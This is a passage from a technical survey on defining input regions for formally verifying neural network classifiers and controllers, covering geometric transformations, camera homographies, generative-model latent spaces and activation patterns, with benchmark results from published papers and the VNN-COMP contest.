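The circularity objection does not apply to these boxes, since their limits come from the rewordings and the embedding, not from the classifier under test. *ANTONIO* (2023), an earlier paper on the same approach, aimed to bring language problems into verification contests, and the safeNLP benchmark has since done this with such boxes.

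### Regions around groups of inputs

One can also divide the input space among the labelled examples, rather than draw a region around each example and its variants. Voronoi cells do this by assigning every input to its nearest training example. The specification then requires a network to give each example's label throughout that example's cell. This is the same as requiring it to follow the nearest-neighbour rule everywhere, except where two examples are equally close, so any network that is more accurate than this rule must violate the specification.

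Clustering the inputs is a less drastic option. DeepSafe (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) chooses regions to verify from groups of inputs with the same label. Casadio and colleagues tried something similar with sentences. A single box around all the sentences of one class can also contain sentences of the other class, so they split the class into clusters and draw a box around each. If a box still contains a sentence from the wrong class, they move one side inward just past it, choosing the side that excludes the fewest sentences from the right class.

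This excludes only the unwanted sentences that are in the dataset. Casadio and colleagues point out that variants of an excluded sentence may remain in the box. If the network classifies them correctly, no verifier can prove the specification.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen tried to combine balls around similar images and found that even a small group can produce a poor region. In a box around an upright 1 and a slanted 1, for example, each pixel can independently take any value between its values in the two images. The box therefore contains an image with both strokes, which looks like a cross, and an image with only the few pixels where the strokes overlap. But it contains the 1s at intermediate angles only if their strokes stay within the pixels that the original two strokes cover.

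## Can rotation, blur or camera movement define the region?

A box around images of an upright 1 and a slanted 1 also contains an image of a cross, because the box lets each pixel vary independently. When a camera tilts or an object moves, the pixels change together in a way we can predict from the geometry. A norm ball fits such changes even worse than a fitted box does.

A row of six pixels that crosses a sharp edge might have the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Moving the edge one pixel to the right changes the row to 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. One pixel has gone from white to black, so the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible. A ball big enough to include the shifted image therefore includes every image, even though nobody would relabel a photograph over a one-pixel shift. With ordinary interpolation, moving the edge by a tenth of a pixel changes one pixel value by 0.1, so a ball of radius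 8/255 lets the edge move by only about 0.03 of a pixel.

The alternative is to describe the change itself. Let T(x, θ) be the image that results from applying a known transformation to the reference input x, where θ is a number such as an angle, a change in brightness or a camera position. The specification becomes:

For all θ between θ_min and θ_max:  f_y(T(x, θ)) > f_k(T(x, θ)) for every label k ≠ y.

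A region defined by one parameter, such as the angle of rotation, is a curve through the space of images, and a region defined by two is a surface. Someone still has to choose the range, since a 6 that turns far enough becomes a 9, but this is easier than choosing ε because an engineer can measure how far a camera bracket lets the camera tilt, and anyone can look at a few images along the curve to check that the label still fits.

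### A moving line and the box around it

Suppose a thin bright line crosses a dark image. Let p be the value of a pixel on the line and q the value of the pixel to its right, so that p = 1 and q = 0 at the start. Moving the line to the right by t pixels, with t between 0 and 1, gives

p = 1 − t,  q = t.

The true region is the straight segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The smallest upright box around it is the unit square, which also contains (0, 0), where the line has vanished, and (1, 1), where it is twice as wide. A specification that required the label "line" throughout the box would be wrong at (0, 0).

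A network that outputs "line" when p + q exceeds 0.5 is correct for every position of the line, because p + q is always 1. Interval arithmetic cannot prove this from the box, since both pixels can be 0 in the box.

One remedy is to split the range of t and put a separate box around each piece. With k equal pieces, the lowest possible value of p + q in any box is 1 − 1/k, so three pieces are enough for a proof. The total area of the boxes also falls to 1/k. The other is to keep both pixels as functions of t. The verifier then adds 1 − t to t, the t terms cancel, and the proof works without splitting the range.

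Splitting requires much more computation when several parameters vary together, because dividing each of d parameters into k pieces produces k^d combinations. Practical methods therefore use both remedies.

### Bounding a rotating image

Rotation is harder because pixel values do not change linearly with the angle. To compute a pixel of the rotated image, a program rotates its position back to a point in the original image and averages the four pixels nearest that point. As the angle grows, the point moves across the original image and may pass over several strokes and gaps. For this reason, *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls geometric robustness intrinsically much harder to verify than norm-ball robustness.

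DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced in 2019, encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines. It finds the lower line as follows:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a few sample angles.
2. Find the line that lies on or below all the samples and is closest to them on average.
3. Work out how far the curve could dip below this line between the samples. This uses a limit on how fast the curve can change: over a short interval, it can fall below its midpoint value by at most that rate times half the interval's width. The program keeps dividing intervals until the answer is precise enough.
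4. Lower the line by that amount, so that it lies below the whole curve.

The same procedure in reverse gives the upper line. A verifier then receives both lines for every pixel as functions of the same angle, so it can cancel terms as in the example above.

Balunović and colleagues give the example of one pixel in an image of a handwritten digit that rotates by up to 45 degrees. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line below these samples is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle. In step 3, they find that this line may be too high by 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02. They subtract both numbers, which gives a final lower bound of 0.97 − 0.90φ. At 0.1 radians, this guarantees a value of at least 0.88. A fixed lower bound for the whole range could be no higher than 0.44, because the pixel falls to that value at 0.7 radians.

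A proof for the enclosure covers every rotated image. But the enclosure still contains images that no rotation produces, so a counterexample may be one of those.

### Adding the transformation to the network

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) builds the transformation out of network layers and places them in front of the classifier. The system, Semantify-NN, holds the reference image fixed and makes the transformation parameter θ the input. The verifier then handles a slightly deeper network with one or two inputs instead of thousands, and a small range around θ = 0 is an ordinary norm ball in those inputs.

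For some colour changes, the extra layers are exact. If a scale from 0 to 6 represents hue (the position on the colour wheel), the red component of a fully saturated colour is

1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

This equals 1 up to h = 1, falls to 0 at h = 2, stays there until h = 4, and rises back to 1 at h = 5, so four ReLU neurons can reproduce it exactly. Brightness and contrast need only a multiplication, an addition and clipping to the range 0 to 1.

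Mohapatra and colleagues compared Semantify-NN with converting each colour change or rotation into a norm ball in pixel space and using the same verifiers. Semantify-NN verified ranges two to three orders of magnitude larger, and splitting the range added another 100% to 300%. They also point out that some changes, such as whole-pixel shifts, need no verifier because there are few enough that a program can run the network on all of them. This does not work for angles, because a network that is right at 30° and at 30.00009° could still be wrong in between.

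Blur can be simpler than rotation, because each blurred pixel is a fixed weighted average of the original pixels. Consider a horizontal motion blur that averages every pixel with its left and right neighbours. It turns the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, which changes the middle pixel by 2/3. A ball that included this blurred image would need a radius far beyond the 0.3 at which people saw digits change. If B(x) is the fully blurred image and θ is the strength of the blur, one can write

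T(x, θ) = (1 − θ)x + θB(x).

Every pixel now changes in proportion to θ, so the region is a straight segment that one linear layer reproduces exactly. The intermediate images are also realistic. At θ = 0.5, the row is 0, 1/6, 2/3, 1/6, 0, as a smear one and a half pixels long would produce. Longer smears require additional segments. A blur whose weights depend on θ in a more complicated way requires approximate bounds, as rotation does.

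### Which ranges verifiers can certify

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, reran DeepG alongside a faster version, Super-DeepG. The best line in step 2 must touch at least one sample, since otherwise one could move it closer to all of them. Super-DeepG therefore tries a line through each sample and keeps the best, which a graphics processor can do for all pixels at once.

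Each row of the table gives results for 100 test images. The scaling range of −1 to 1 must be in per cent, and the translation range is presumably in pixels.

| Task | Size of each piece | Correct before the change | Certified | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° either way | 1° | 98% | 98% | 211 | 0.40 |
| Same | 6° | 98% | 86% | 48 | 1.14 |
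| MNIST, translation up to 1 in each direction | 0.2 | 99% | 98% | 461 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° either way | 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% either way | 1% | 79% | 69% (DeepG), 75% (Super-DeepG) | 248 | 0.83 |

For MNIST rotations, the verifiers proved robustness over a 60° range for every correctly classified digit. No useful norm ball could contain these images. The piece size matters as much as the method. When the range was split into pieces of 6° instead of 1°, 12 of those digits could no longer be proved robust, although the network was the same. The speed-up comes partly from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

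A tighter enclosure can replace some of the splitting. The 2024 paper on piecewise linear approximation bounds each pixel with several joined lines instead of one. On MNIST rotation with 6° pieces, its method certified 91% of the digits, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG.

The opposite strategy is to use loose bounds and extremely small pieces. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier of this type, FGV, which was 60 to 42,600 times faster than its predecessors and therefore fast enough to use during training. They also applied it to a network for autonomous driving. Cohen and colleagues found that FGV does poorly on networks not trained for it. On the CIFAR-10 rotation task above, it certified 23% of the images with pieces of 0.00002°, and using pieces ten times smaller, or ten million per image, brought no improvement. Super-DeepG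 certified 65% with 20 pieces per image.

On CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGV, however, the two verifiers certified almost the same share, about 63%. Training can make loose bounds sufficient to certify a network against rotations, just as certified training does for norm balls.

Larger photographs remain difficult to certify. Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5° in either direction on the verification contest's TinyImageNet network, which had no special training for geometric changes. FGV certified 10% before running out of memory.

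### Moving the camera

Turning a camera sideways, unlike rotating a flat picture, makes one side of a road sign larger in the image than the other. For a flat object, a formula called a homography gives the exact position of each point after the camera moves. The formula divides by the point's depth, which makes a pixel's value change more irregularly as the camera moves. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) plot a pixel in a picture of a stop sign as it goes from black to white and then to grey while the camera turns through 10°.

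They extended the bounding method above to these formulas and tested contest networks on 100 images from each of three datasets, including GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. In each row, one camera parameter varies and the others stay fixed.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (turning about the viewing direction), 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down), 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
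| Yaw (turning sideways), 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Moving along the x-axis, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Moving along the y-axis, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Moving along the z-axis, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The traffic signs suit the method best because they really are flat, but the verifier proved nothing about them. This may be partly because the verifier ran out of time on 178 GTSRB cases. The distances for MNIST and CIFAR-10 have little physical meaning. Durand and colleagues had to estimate a focal length for each dataset, and a different estimate would change how much an image moves.

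The results also depend strongly on the range. For sideways turns on MNIST, the share of images certified falls from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. Wider ranges make the enclosures looser, so the failure to certify any images at 10° does not show that the network fails there. Durand and colleagues suggest splitting the range, which made a large difference in the rotation experiments.

Their most practical test uses a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue a landing. The verifier certified 16% of the images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°. An airliner approaching at around 70 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in less than two thousandths of a second. The network had no robustness training, so better results may be possible, but these ranges are far too small for the task.

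The contest's own camera benchmark, MetaRoom, uses much smaller movements. Its designers computed images of indoor objects from a dense three-dimensional scan of each room. According to Ladner and colleagues, the camera moves by around 0.01 millimetres or turns by around 0.00025°. If an image 56 pixels wide spans 60°, this turn shifts its contents by about 0.0002 of a pixel.

MetaRoom also discards the relations between pixels. It projects the scene for the allowed camera positions, records the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and gives the verifier the resulting box of 5,376 independent ranges, with no information about the camera. As in the example of the moving line, such a box fits well only if the movement is tiny.

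Three verifiers each solved 99 of the 100 instances in 2026, proving 93 and finding counterexamples for 6. The proofs cover the camera movement as long as the recorded ranges are correct, and Kaulen and colleagues give the same ranges for the 2025 contest. The counterexamples are less informative, because the box contains images that no camera position would produce. Since almost every instance is solved, the benchmark could include larger movements, preferably with the camera position as the input.

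### Changes that are not on the list

A proof about rotation covers only rotation. Durand and colleagues assume that the scene is flat, nothing blocks the view as the camera moves, and the lens distortion is known. They count lens flare and snow among the more complex changes that neither norm balls nor their own camera formulas describe. Nobody has a simple formula for snow, which is one reason to learn transformations from data.

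Real changes also happen together. A car's camera may tilt, move forward and receive less light all at once, and separate proofs for the three changes do not cover the combination. DeepG can handle combinations, but the number of pieces multiplies. The MNIST rotations above used 60 pieces and the translations 100, so combining them with the same splits would take 6,000. Using ten pieces for each of the six ways a camera can move and turn would take a million.

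The formula may also be inaccurate for the changes it does cover. When a picture turns or shifts, some pixels come from outside the original frame, and the program has to make up their values, usually by setting them to black. On CIFAR-10 with sideways turns of up to 2.5°, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of images when they filled these pixels with black and 42% when they mirrored the edge of the picture instead. The network and the range of angles were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the made-up pixels.

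Transformation regions do not solve the coverage problem for new objects. Another person's handwritten 4 is practically never an exact rotation of the reference 4, so these regions would probably cover no more held-out digits than norm balls do. They can cover further pictures of the same object, but sensor noise moves a real second picture slightly off the curve of transformed images.

A small norm ball can account for the noise. The region becomes all images T(x, θ) + δ in which no entry of δ exceeds ε in size. This is easy to verify because the verifier only has to lower each pixel's lower line by ε and raise its upper line by ε. In the example of the moving line, p + q can then fall to 1 − 2ε, so the proof works for every ε below 0.25. A plain norm ball would need a radius of 1 to include the same movement. Because ε only has to cover noise, it can stay well below the radii at which people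 saw labels change.

The same ε also covers noise that was in the picture before it moved, such as specks of dirt on a sign. Interpolation takes weighted averages of pixel values, and averaging changes of at most ε cannot produce a change larger than ε.

A small ε around the transformed image may not cover errors in the transformation itself. Shifting the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Shifting it back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, so the middle pixel is now wrong by 0.5. A real camera that moved back would record the original row again. This also weakens the method of verifying each input as it arrives, because the reverse transformation may not recover the original image. One could measure the error by photographing the same scene from two known positions and comparing the second photograph with the one computed from the first. If sharp edges make the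 difference large, an ε large enough to cover it would bring back the norm ball's problem of including images whose correct label is unclear.

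## Can a generative model define the region?

People can photograph snow, or a street at dusk, even though neither has a formula. A generative model is a neural network that learns from examples to turn a few numbers, called latent variables, into an image. If it learns what snow does to a picture, its latent variables can play the part that the angle plays for rotation. Write g(x, z) for the image that it produces from the reference input x and latent variables z. The specification becomes:

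For all z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε:  f_y(g(x, z)) > f_k(g(x, z)) for every label k ≠ y.

Because g is also a neural network, one can place it in front of the classifier and give the verifier the combined network. Semantify-NN does the same with hand-written transformations.

In an early version, *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) draws a straight line between the latent codes of two pictures of a head at different angles and follows it through the generator and the classifier. The line breaks into pieces wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Better generators produce more pieces, so the method merges small neighbouring pieces into boxes. It also tracks what share of the original line each piece represents. If pieces that make up 90% of the line provably get the right label, the classifier is right on at least 90% of the line.

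### Learning changes from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs that consist of an original image and a changed version of it. They train a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which has three parts:

- The encoder receives both images and produces a latent code for the change, in the form of a mean and a spread for each latent variable.
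- The prior network receives only the original and predicts which codes to expect.
- The decoder receives the original and a code, and tries to reproduce the changed image.

Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises differences between the encoder's codes and the prior network's prediction. The penalty is needed because a new image has no changed version to encode, so the codes for its specification must come from the prior network.

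The region is a ball around the predicted mean μ(x), with each latent variable measured in units of its predicted spread σ(x):

z = μ(x) + uσ(x), for all u with Euclidean length at most ε.

Wong and Kolter choose ε by encoding the pairs in a held-out validation set and taking the largest distance from the predicted mean. This sets the radius from data, which is not possible for an ordinary norm ball. But they acknowledge that a ball large enough to cover every validation pair may also include unwanted changes.

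They check the result on test pairs. The approximation error is the squared distance from a real changed image to the closest image in the region, and a low value means the region nearly contains the real change. The overapproximation error is the distance to the furthest image in the region.

| Dataset | Changes | Radius | Approximation error | Overapproximation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation, scaling and position | 14 | 0.11 | 1.03 |
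| CIFAR-10 | 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital damage | 28 | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| Indoor scenes | 25 lighting conditions | 17 | 0.006 | 0.13 |

Wong and Kolter prove that a CVAE with a low enough training loss has a low approximation error. No such theorem exists for the overapproximation error, because training controls only averages. They illustrate this with a spike-shaped error function. A spike 10 units high and 0.02 wide adds less than 0.05 to the average, but a verifier searching for the worst case could find it.

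The method needs little data per image. On MNIST, training on one changed version of each digit gave about the same approximation error as training on unlimited versions. The method does badly on random noise, however. When Wong and Kolter trained a CVAE on pixel noise of up to 0.3, the approximation error was at least 0.25, more than twice the error for rotations. Independent noise in 784 pixels has no short description, so a norm ball is the better region for it.

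### Verifying the joined network

Wong and Kolter certified CIFAR-10 classifiers by randomized smoothing, adding noise to the latent variables instead of the pixels. Their best classifier had a certified accuracy of 39.4% at radius 3.9, the median distance of the real changes from the predicted mean. At radius 10.2, which covers three quarters of the real changes, its certified accuracy was zero.

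Smoothing gives guarantees that hold with high probability. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) wanted proofs that hold with certainty, so in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* they ran the verifier Marabou on the joined network. The generator's last layer made this difficult. Image generators usually end in sigmoid functions, 1/(1 + e^−v), which keep each pixel value between 0 and 1. An MNIST generator has 784 of them and a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072, one per pixel value. A sigmoid is curved everywhere, so a verifier cannot split it into straight pieces as it can a ReLU.

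Suppose a sigmoid's input v lies between −4 and 4. A common approximation encloses the curve between two parallel lines, one through each end. At v = 0 the true output is 0.5, but the lines allow anything from 0.09 to 0.91. The verifier may then report a counterexample in which a pixel that should be mid-grey is almost black, which the generator could never produce.

Wu and colleagues tighten the enclosure only where this happens:

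1. Try to prove the specification with the rough enclosure.
2. If a counterexample appears, compute the true value of every sigmoid in it. If they all match, the counterexample is real.
3. Otherwise, choose some of the sigmoids that do not match. For each, add a bound made of two straight segments that meet at the true value and do not cut the curve. Then try again.

In the example, a suitable lower bound is 0.5 + 0.25v for negative v and 0.5 + 0.12v for positive v. It rules out the false black pixel and also excludes false values nearby. At v = 1, where the true output is 0.73, the lowest permitted value rises from 0.11 to 0.62. The program adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit each round after that, because bounding every sigmoid finely from the start was much slower. The gain was modest. For one pair of CIFAR-10 networks, the average radius that Marabou could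 prove against fog rose from 0.273 to 0.287.

The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images Wu and colleagues could certify, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. δ is the radius of the latent ball.

| Dataset | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
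| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | Shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The verifier may have timed out on some of the uncertified images, so the sharp fall for shear does not prove that the classifier fails there. Most of these changes don't need a learned generator. Brightness, contrast, scale and rotation all have formulas, and DeepG, which uses the formula for rotation, certified nearly all the MNIST digits in its test for rotations of up to 30° in either direction, though on a different network. Fog is the best case for a learned generator, but the fog in this experiment came from a program that adds haze to clear pictures. Wong and Kolter's lighting dataset is a better test of the idea because it consists of photographs of real scenes.

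Wu and colleagues also found that testing on generated images is a poor substitute for a proof. Two MNIST classifiers trained in different ways classified 78.7% and 79.5% of sheared test images correctly. At δ = 0.1, the verifier certified 37.0% of the sampled images for one and 73.8% for the other. A classifier trained specifically on this kind of change did best on both measures, with 96.5% classified correctly and 86.6% certified.

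The verification contest has included a benchmark from this work since 2023. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes one network, which joins a generator of sheared digits to an MNIST classifier. Ladner and colleagues reprint this description for 2026, when the benchmark had 72 instances. The latent ball is centred on the average change predicted for the image, so the original digit may lie outside the region.

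### Controllers that steer by camera

The generators above alter a picture that somebody already has. A generator can also make pictures from nothing but a description of the situation, which removes the need for a reference image. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used one to verify a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who developed Reluplex.)

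The controller receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels from a camera on the wing. It estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ. The generator takes the true p and θ plus two latent variables for variations such as where the dashes of the centre line fall in the image. The joined network has four inputs instead of 128, and they include the true position, so nobody has to label the images.

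Having few inputs also makes it feasible to split the whole input space. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angle in each. From these they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach at each successive step. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. If the heading error is below 10°, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there.

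This is much closer to what an engineer wants to know than whether a label stays the same under small changes to one photograph. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes replacing the camera with a generator as the state of the art for such controllers, and notes that safety properties usually concern positions and speeds, not pixels. A related contest benchmark, LinearizeNN, reuses the taxiing network to test whether its output stays within a fixed margin of a simpler linear model.

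Another contest benchmark, cGAN, concerns a car with a vehicle ahead of it. In a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), a generator is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. The benchmark's generator takes a distance and four latent variables and produces an image of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, so the verifier searches only five dimensions even though the image has more than a thousand pixels. According to Ladner and colleagues, the two best tools each solved 20 of the 21 instances in 2026, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12.

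The second half of the joined network is the discriminator, not a car's actual perception system. The discriminator also estimates the distance to the vehicle, and the specification requires this estimate to match the distance given to the generator. The benchmark therefore tests whether the generator produces the scene specified by its inputs.

### Real images that the generator misses

A proof about the joined network covers only the images that the generator can produce, so the generator is part of the specification. If the generator never produces images of snow at night, the proof does not cover them.

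Real images almost always differ slightly from anything even a good generator can produce. The taxiing generator has four inputs, so its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and a camera image would practically never lie exactly on it. Strict coverage, as measured for norm balls, would be close to zero. Katz and colleagues therefore compute the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. They can use a verifier for this too, because finding the nearest image is a search over the same four inputs.

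The measurement exposed a serious fault in one of Katz and colleagues' generators. They needed a simpler version of their original generator because verifiers work best with plain ReLU networks. One attempt, trained to fool the discriminator, produced only views from between the dashes of the centre line. In this fault, called mode collapse, a generator settles on a few images that pass as real and stops producing others. A second network, trained to copy the original generator's output, came much closer to the real images, so they used it for the proofs. Proofs using the collapsed generator would not have covered much of what the camera sees.

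The remaining distances still matter. On this scale, a distance of 1 is equivalent to changing one pixel from white to black, or every pixel by 0.09. If Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 pixels run from 0 to 1, their approximation error corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.07 per pixel, or 18 brightness steps. That is more than twice the customary radius of 8/255, and much smaller differences can change a network's output. Adding a norm ball around each generated image, as one can for rotation, would cover these differences if the ball were large enough. Katz and colleagues leave the combination of generated variation and noise to future work.

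A small distance to the available data is also informative only to the extent that the data represent real conditions. The taxiing images came from a flight simulator and show 200 metres of one runway. Katz and colleagues list other weather and times of day as further work. Wu and colleagues note that collecting the right pairs can be expensive, for example when someone must photograph the same street at different times of day.

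### Generated images with the wrong meaning

A generator can also produce images that do not match their intended label. If changing a latent variable for handwriting style turns a 4 into a 9, the specification requires the classifier to call the 9 a 4. An L-infinity ball has the same fault when it contains an image of a different digit.

The overapproximation error is a weak test of whether the region is correct. Two rotated versions of a 4 can differ at many pixels and still both be 4s, so a correct region can have a large error. For this reason, Wong and Kolter say that reducing the error is not always desirable. They also looked at the generated images that fooled their classifiers and judged that they still looked like reasonable corruptions. A stronger check would be to show such images to a panel of people, as Tramèr and colleagues did with altered digits.

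In the taxiing study, the initial verification results showed that the generator often produced visual artefacts when its latent variables were near the ends of their range, −1 and 1. Katz and colleagues reduced the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36% of the latent square, and found that the distances to the training images did not get much worse. The change was sensible, but it shows how much the specification depends on judgement. Someone who removes the part of the range where proofs fail could also remove valid images that the controller handles badly.

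Wu and colleagues see some benefit in such failures, because a person can look at a counterexample, decide whether the classifier misread a good image or the generator made a bad one, and learn what to fix. A successful proof gives no image to inspect, so they want people to validate the generated changes as well as the counterexamples. The cGAN benchmark automates part of this check, but it does so with a network trained alongside the generator, and the two may make the same mistakes.

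### A ball in latent space is still a norm ball

Defining the ball in latent space makes its contents more realistic but does not determine how large the ball should be. In Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 model, a radius of 5 includes all the motion blur and leaves out snow, frost and fog. A reader could not infer this from the radius alone. Anyone can understand a rotation limit of 10°, but a latent radius has meaning only for one trained generator.

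Wu and colleagues showed how much this matters by measuring the average latent radius within which they could prove two CIFAR-10 classifiers robust to fog, using two generators for each classifier.

| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.287 | 0.194 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.253 | 0.172 |

Replacing the generator changes the result by about a third, while replacing the classifier changes it by about a ninth. Certified radii are therefore useful for comparing classifiers only if the classifiers share a generator. Wu and colleagues point out that even then, the predicted spread σ(x) differs between images, so the same δ allows a larger change to some images than to others.

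Small latent balls, like norm balls on pixels, can leave out most real changes. The contest's distribution-shift network has 792 inputs, presumably the 784 pixels of the fixed digit and eight latent variables. CVAE training pushes the codes of real changes towards independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 in the units of δ. If the codes followed those distributions exactly, letting all eight variables range from −0.1 to 0.1 would cover fewer than two in a billion real changes. A range of −0.5 to 0.5 would cover about one in 2,000. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because one or two numbers are enough to describe a digit's slant and most of the eight variables may have little effect. If only one variable mattered, the shares would be 8% and 38%. The actual share could be estimated by encoding held-out pairs and counting how many fall inside the verified ball.

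### Newer generators

Most of this work uses small generators of types that predate today's image models. The largest networks in the 2026 cGAN benchmark have 68 million parameters, and some contain a vision transformer, but their images are at most 64 pixels wide. The classifiers are also small. In 2025, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* listed popular architectures such as ResNet as too large for the method of Wu and colleagues.

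*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) replaces the latent ball with convex polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. One of its specifications requires a driving network to turn right for every image in the right-turn polytope.

Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, are much harder to verify because each step runs the network again. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) verified a small diffusion model that generates planned paths instead of images. The paper made this feasible by shortening the paths, using few steps, and choosing a version in which randomness enters only at the start. Verification still took considerably longer than for a generative adversarial network, and the paper describes the result as a first step. Verifying a classifier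 on photographs from a full-size diffusion model would be a far larger problem.

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids image generators, partly because they need enough training data for every kind of change. It studies models that place pictures and text in a shared embedding space, and uses text prompts to define a direction in that space for each kind of change. A formula then gives the interval along this direction over which the model's answer stays the same. The method can therefore handle changes that nobody has collected pairs for. But the guarantee concerns points in the embedding space, so one must again measure whether a real photograph taken in fog lies near the line that the word "fog" defines.

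## How can the network's own activation patterns define the region?

Handwritten 1s can differ greatly in their pixels and still switch on mostly the same neurons. BaVerLy and shared certificates use this overlap to save verification time. Geng, Le and colleagues use it to define the region as every input that puts certain neurons in certain states. Defining the region this way requires no radius, reference input or separately trained generator.

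In the earlier example, the test image of a 1 is 0.53 away from the closest training image, much farther than the adversarial example at 0.2. But the two genuine 1s share a pattern of neuron states that the adversarial example lacks.

### Patterns and the inputs that follow them

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies the ReLU to the result. The neuron is on if that result is positive and off otherwise. In a trained network, the input alone determines which neurons are on.

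A neural activation pattern (NAP) is a pair (A, D) of sets of neurons that have no neuron in common. An input follows the pattern if every neuron in A is on and every neuron in D is off. All other neurons are free to be in either state. Write s_v(x) for the sum that neuron v computes on input x. The pattern's region is then:

R(A, D) = all x with s_v(x) > 0 for every v in A and s_v(x) ≤ 0 for every v in D.

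Each neuron added to A or D imposes one more condition, so it can shrink the region but never enlarge it. If both sets are empty, every input follows the pattern. If the pattern fixes every neuron in the network, it may fit only one real image.

A pattern refers to the neurons of one network, so a retrained network needs new patterns. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) contrasts patterns with its own specifications, which can apply to other networks and which people can check using knowledge of the task.

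### Mining a pattern from training data

Geng, Le and colleagues use a simple algorithm to find a pattern for each class:

1. Run the network on every training input of the class and count how often each neuron is on.
2. Put a neuron in A if it is on for at least a share δ of these inputs.
3. Put a neuron in D if it is on for at most a share 1 − δ, which means that it is off for at least a share δ.
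4. Leave all other neurons free.

The share δ must be above one half, since otherwise a neuron could qualify for both sets.

Lowering δ makes the region smaller because an input has more conditions to meet. A neuron that is on for 97% of a digit's images is free at δ = 0.99 but belongs to A at δ = 0.95. Every neuron that qualifies at 0.99 also qualifies at 0.95, so the region at 0.95 lies inside the region at 0.99. Geng, Le and colleagues confusingly describe lowering δ as relaxing the pattern.

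The share of training inputs that follow the whole pattern can be much lower than δ. The paper's formal definition requires this share to be at least δ, but the algorithm, which Geng, Le and colleagues call approximate, tests each neuron separately. Geng, Wang and colleagues later mined a pattern of 751 neurons for the digit 0 at δ = 0.99, and only 79.5% of the training images of that digit follow it. Each neuron can be in the wrong state for up to 1% of the images, and one wrong neuron excludes an image. If every neuron were wrong for its own random 1%, only about one image in 2,000 would follow the pattern. The actual share is much higher because many neurons are more consistent than 99%, or because the neurons are wrong on the same unusual images.

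### A network with six neurons

Geng, Le and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs and six neurons. It correctly classifies 20 points in the plane, ten green and ten red. The points produce five different combinations of neuron states.

| Class | Points | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 8 | on | off | off | on | off | on |
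| Green | 2 | on | on | off | on | off | on |
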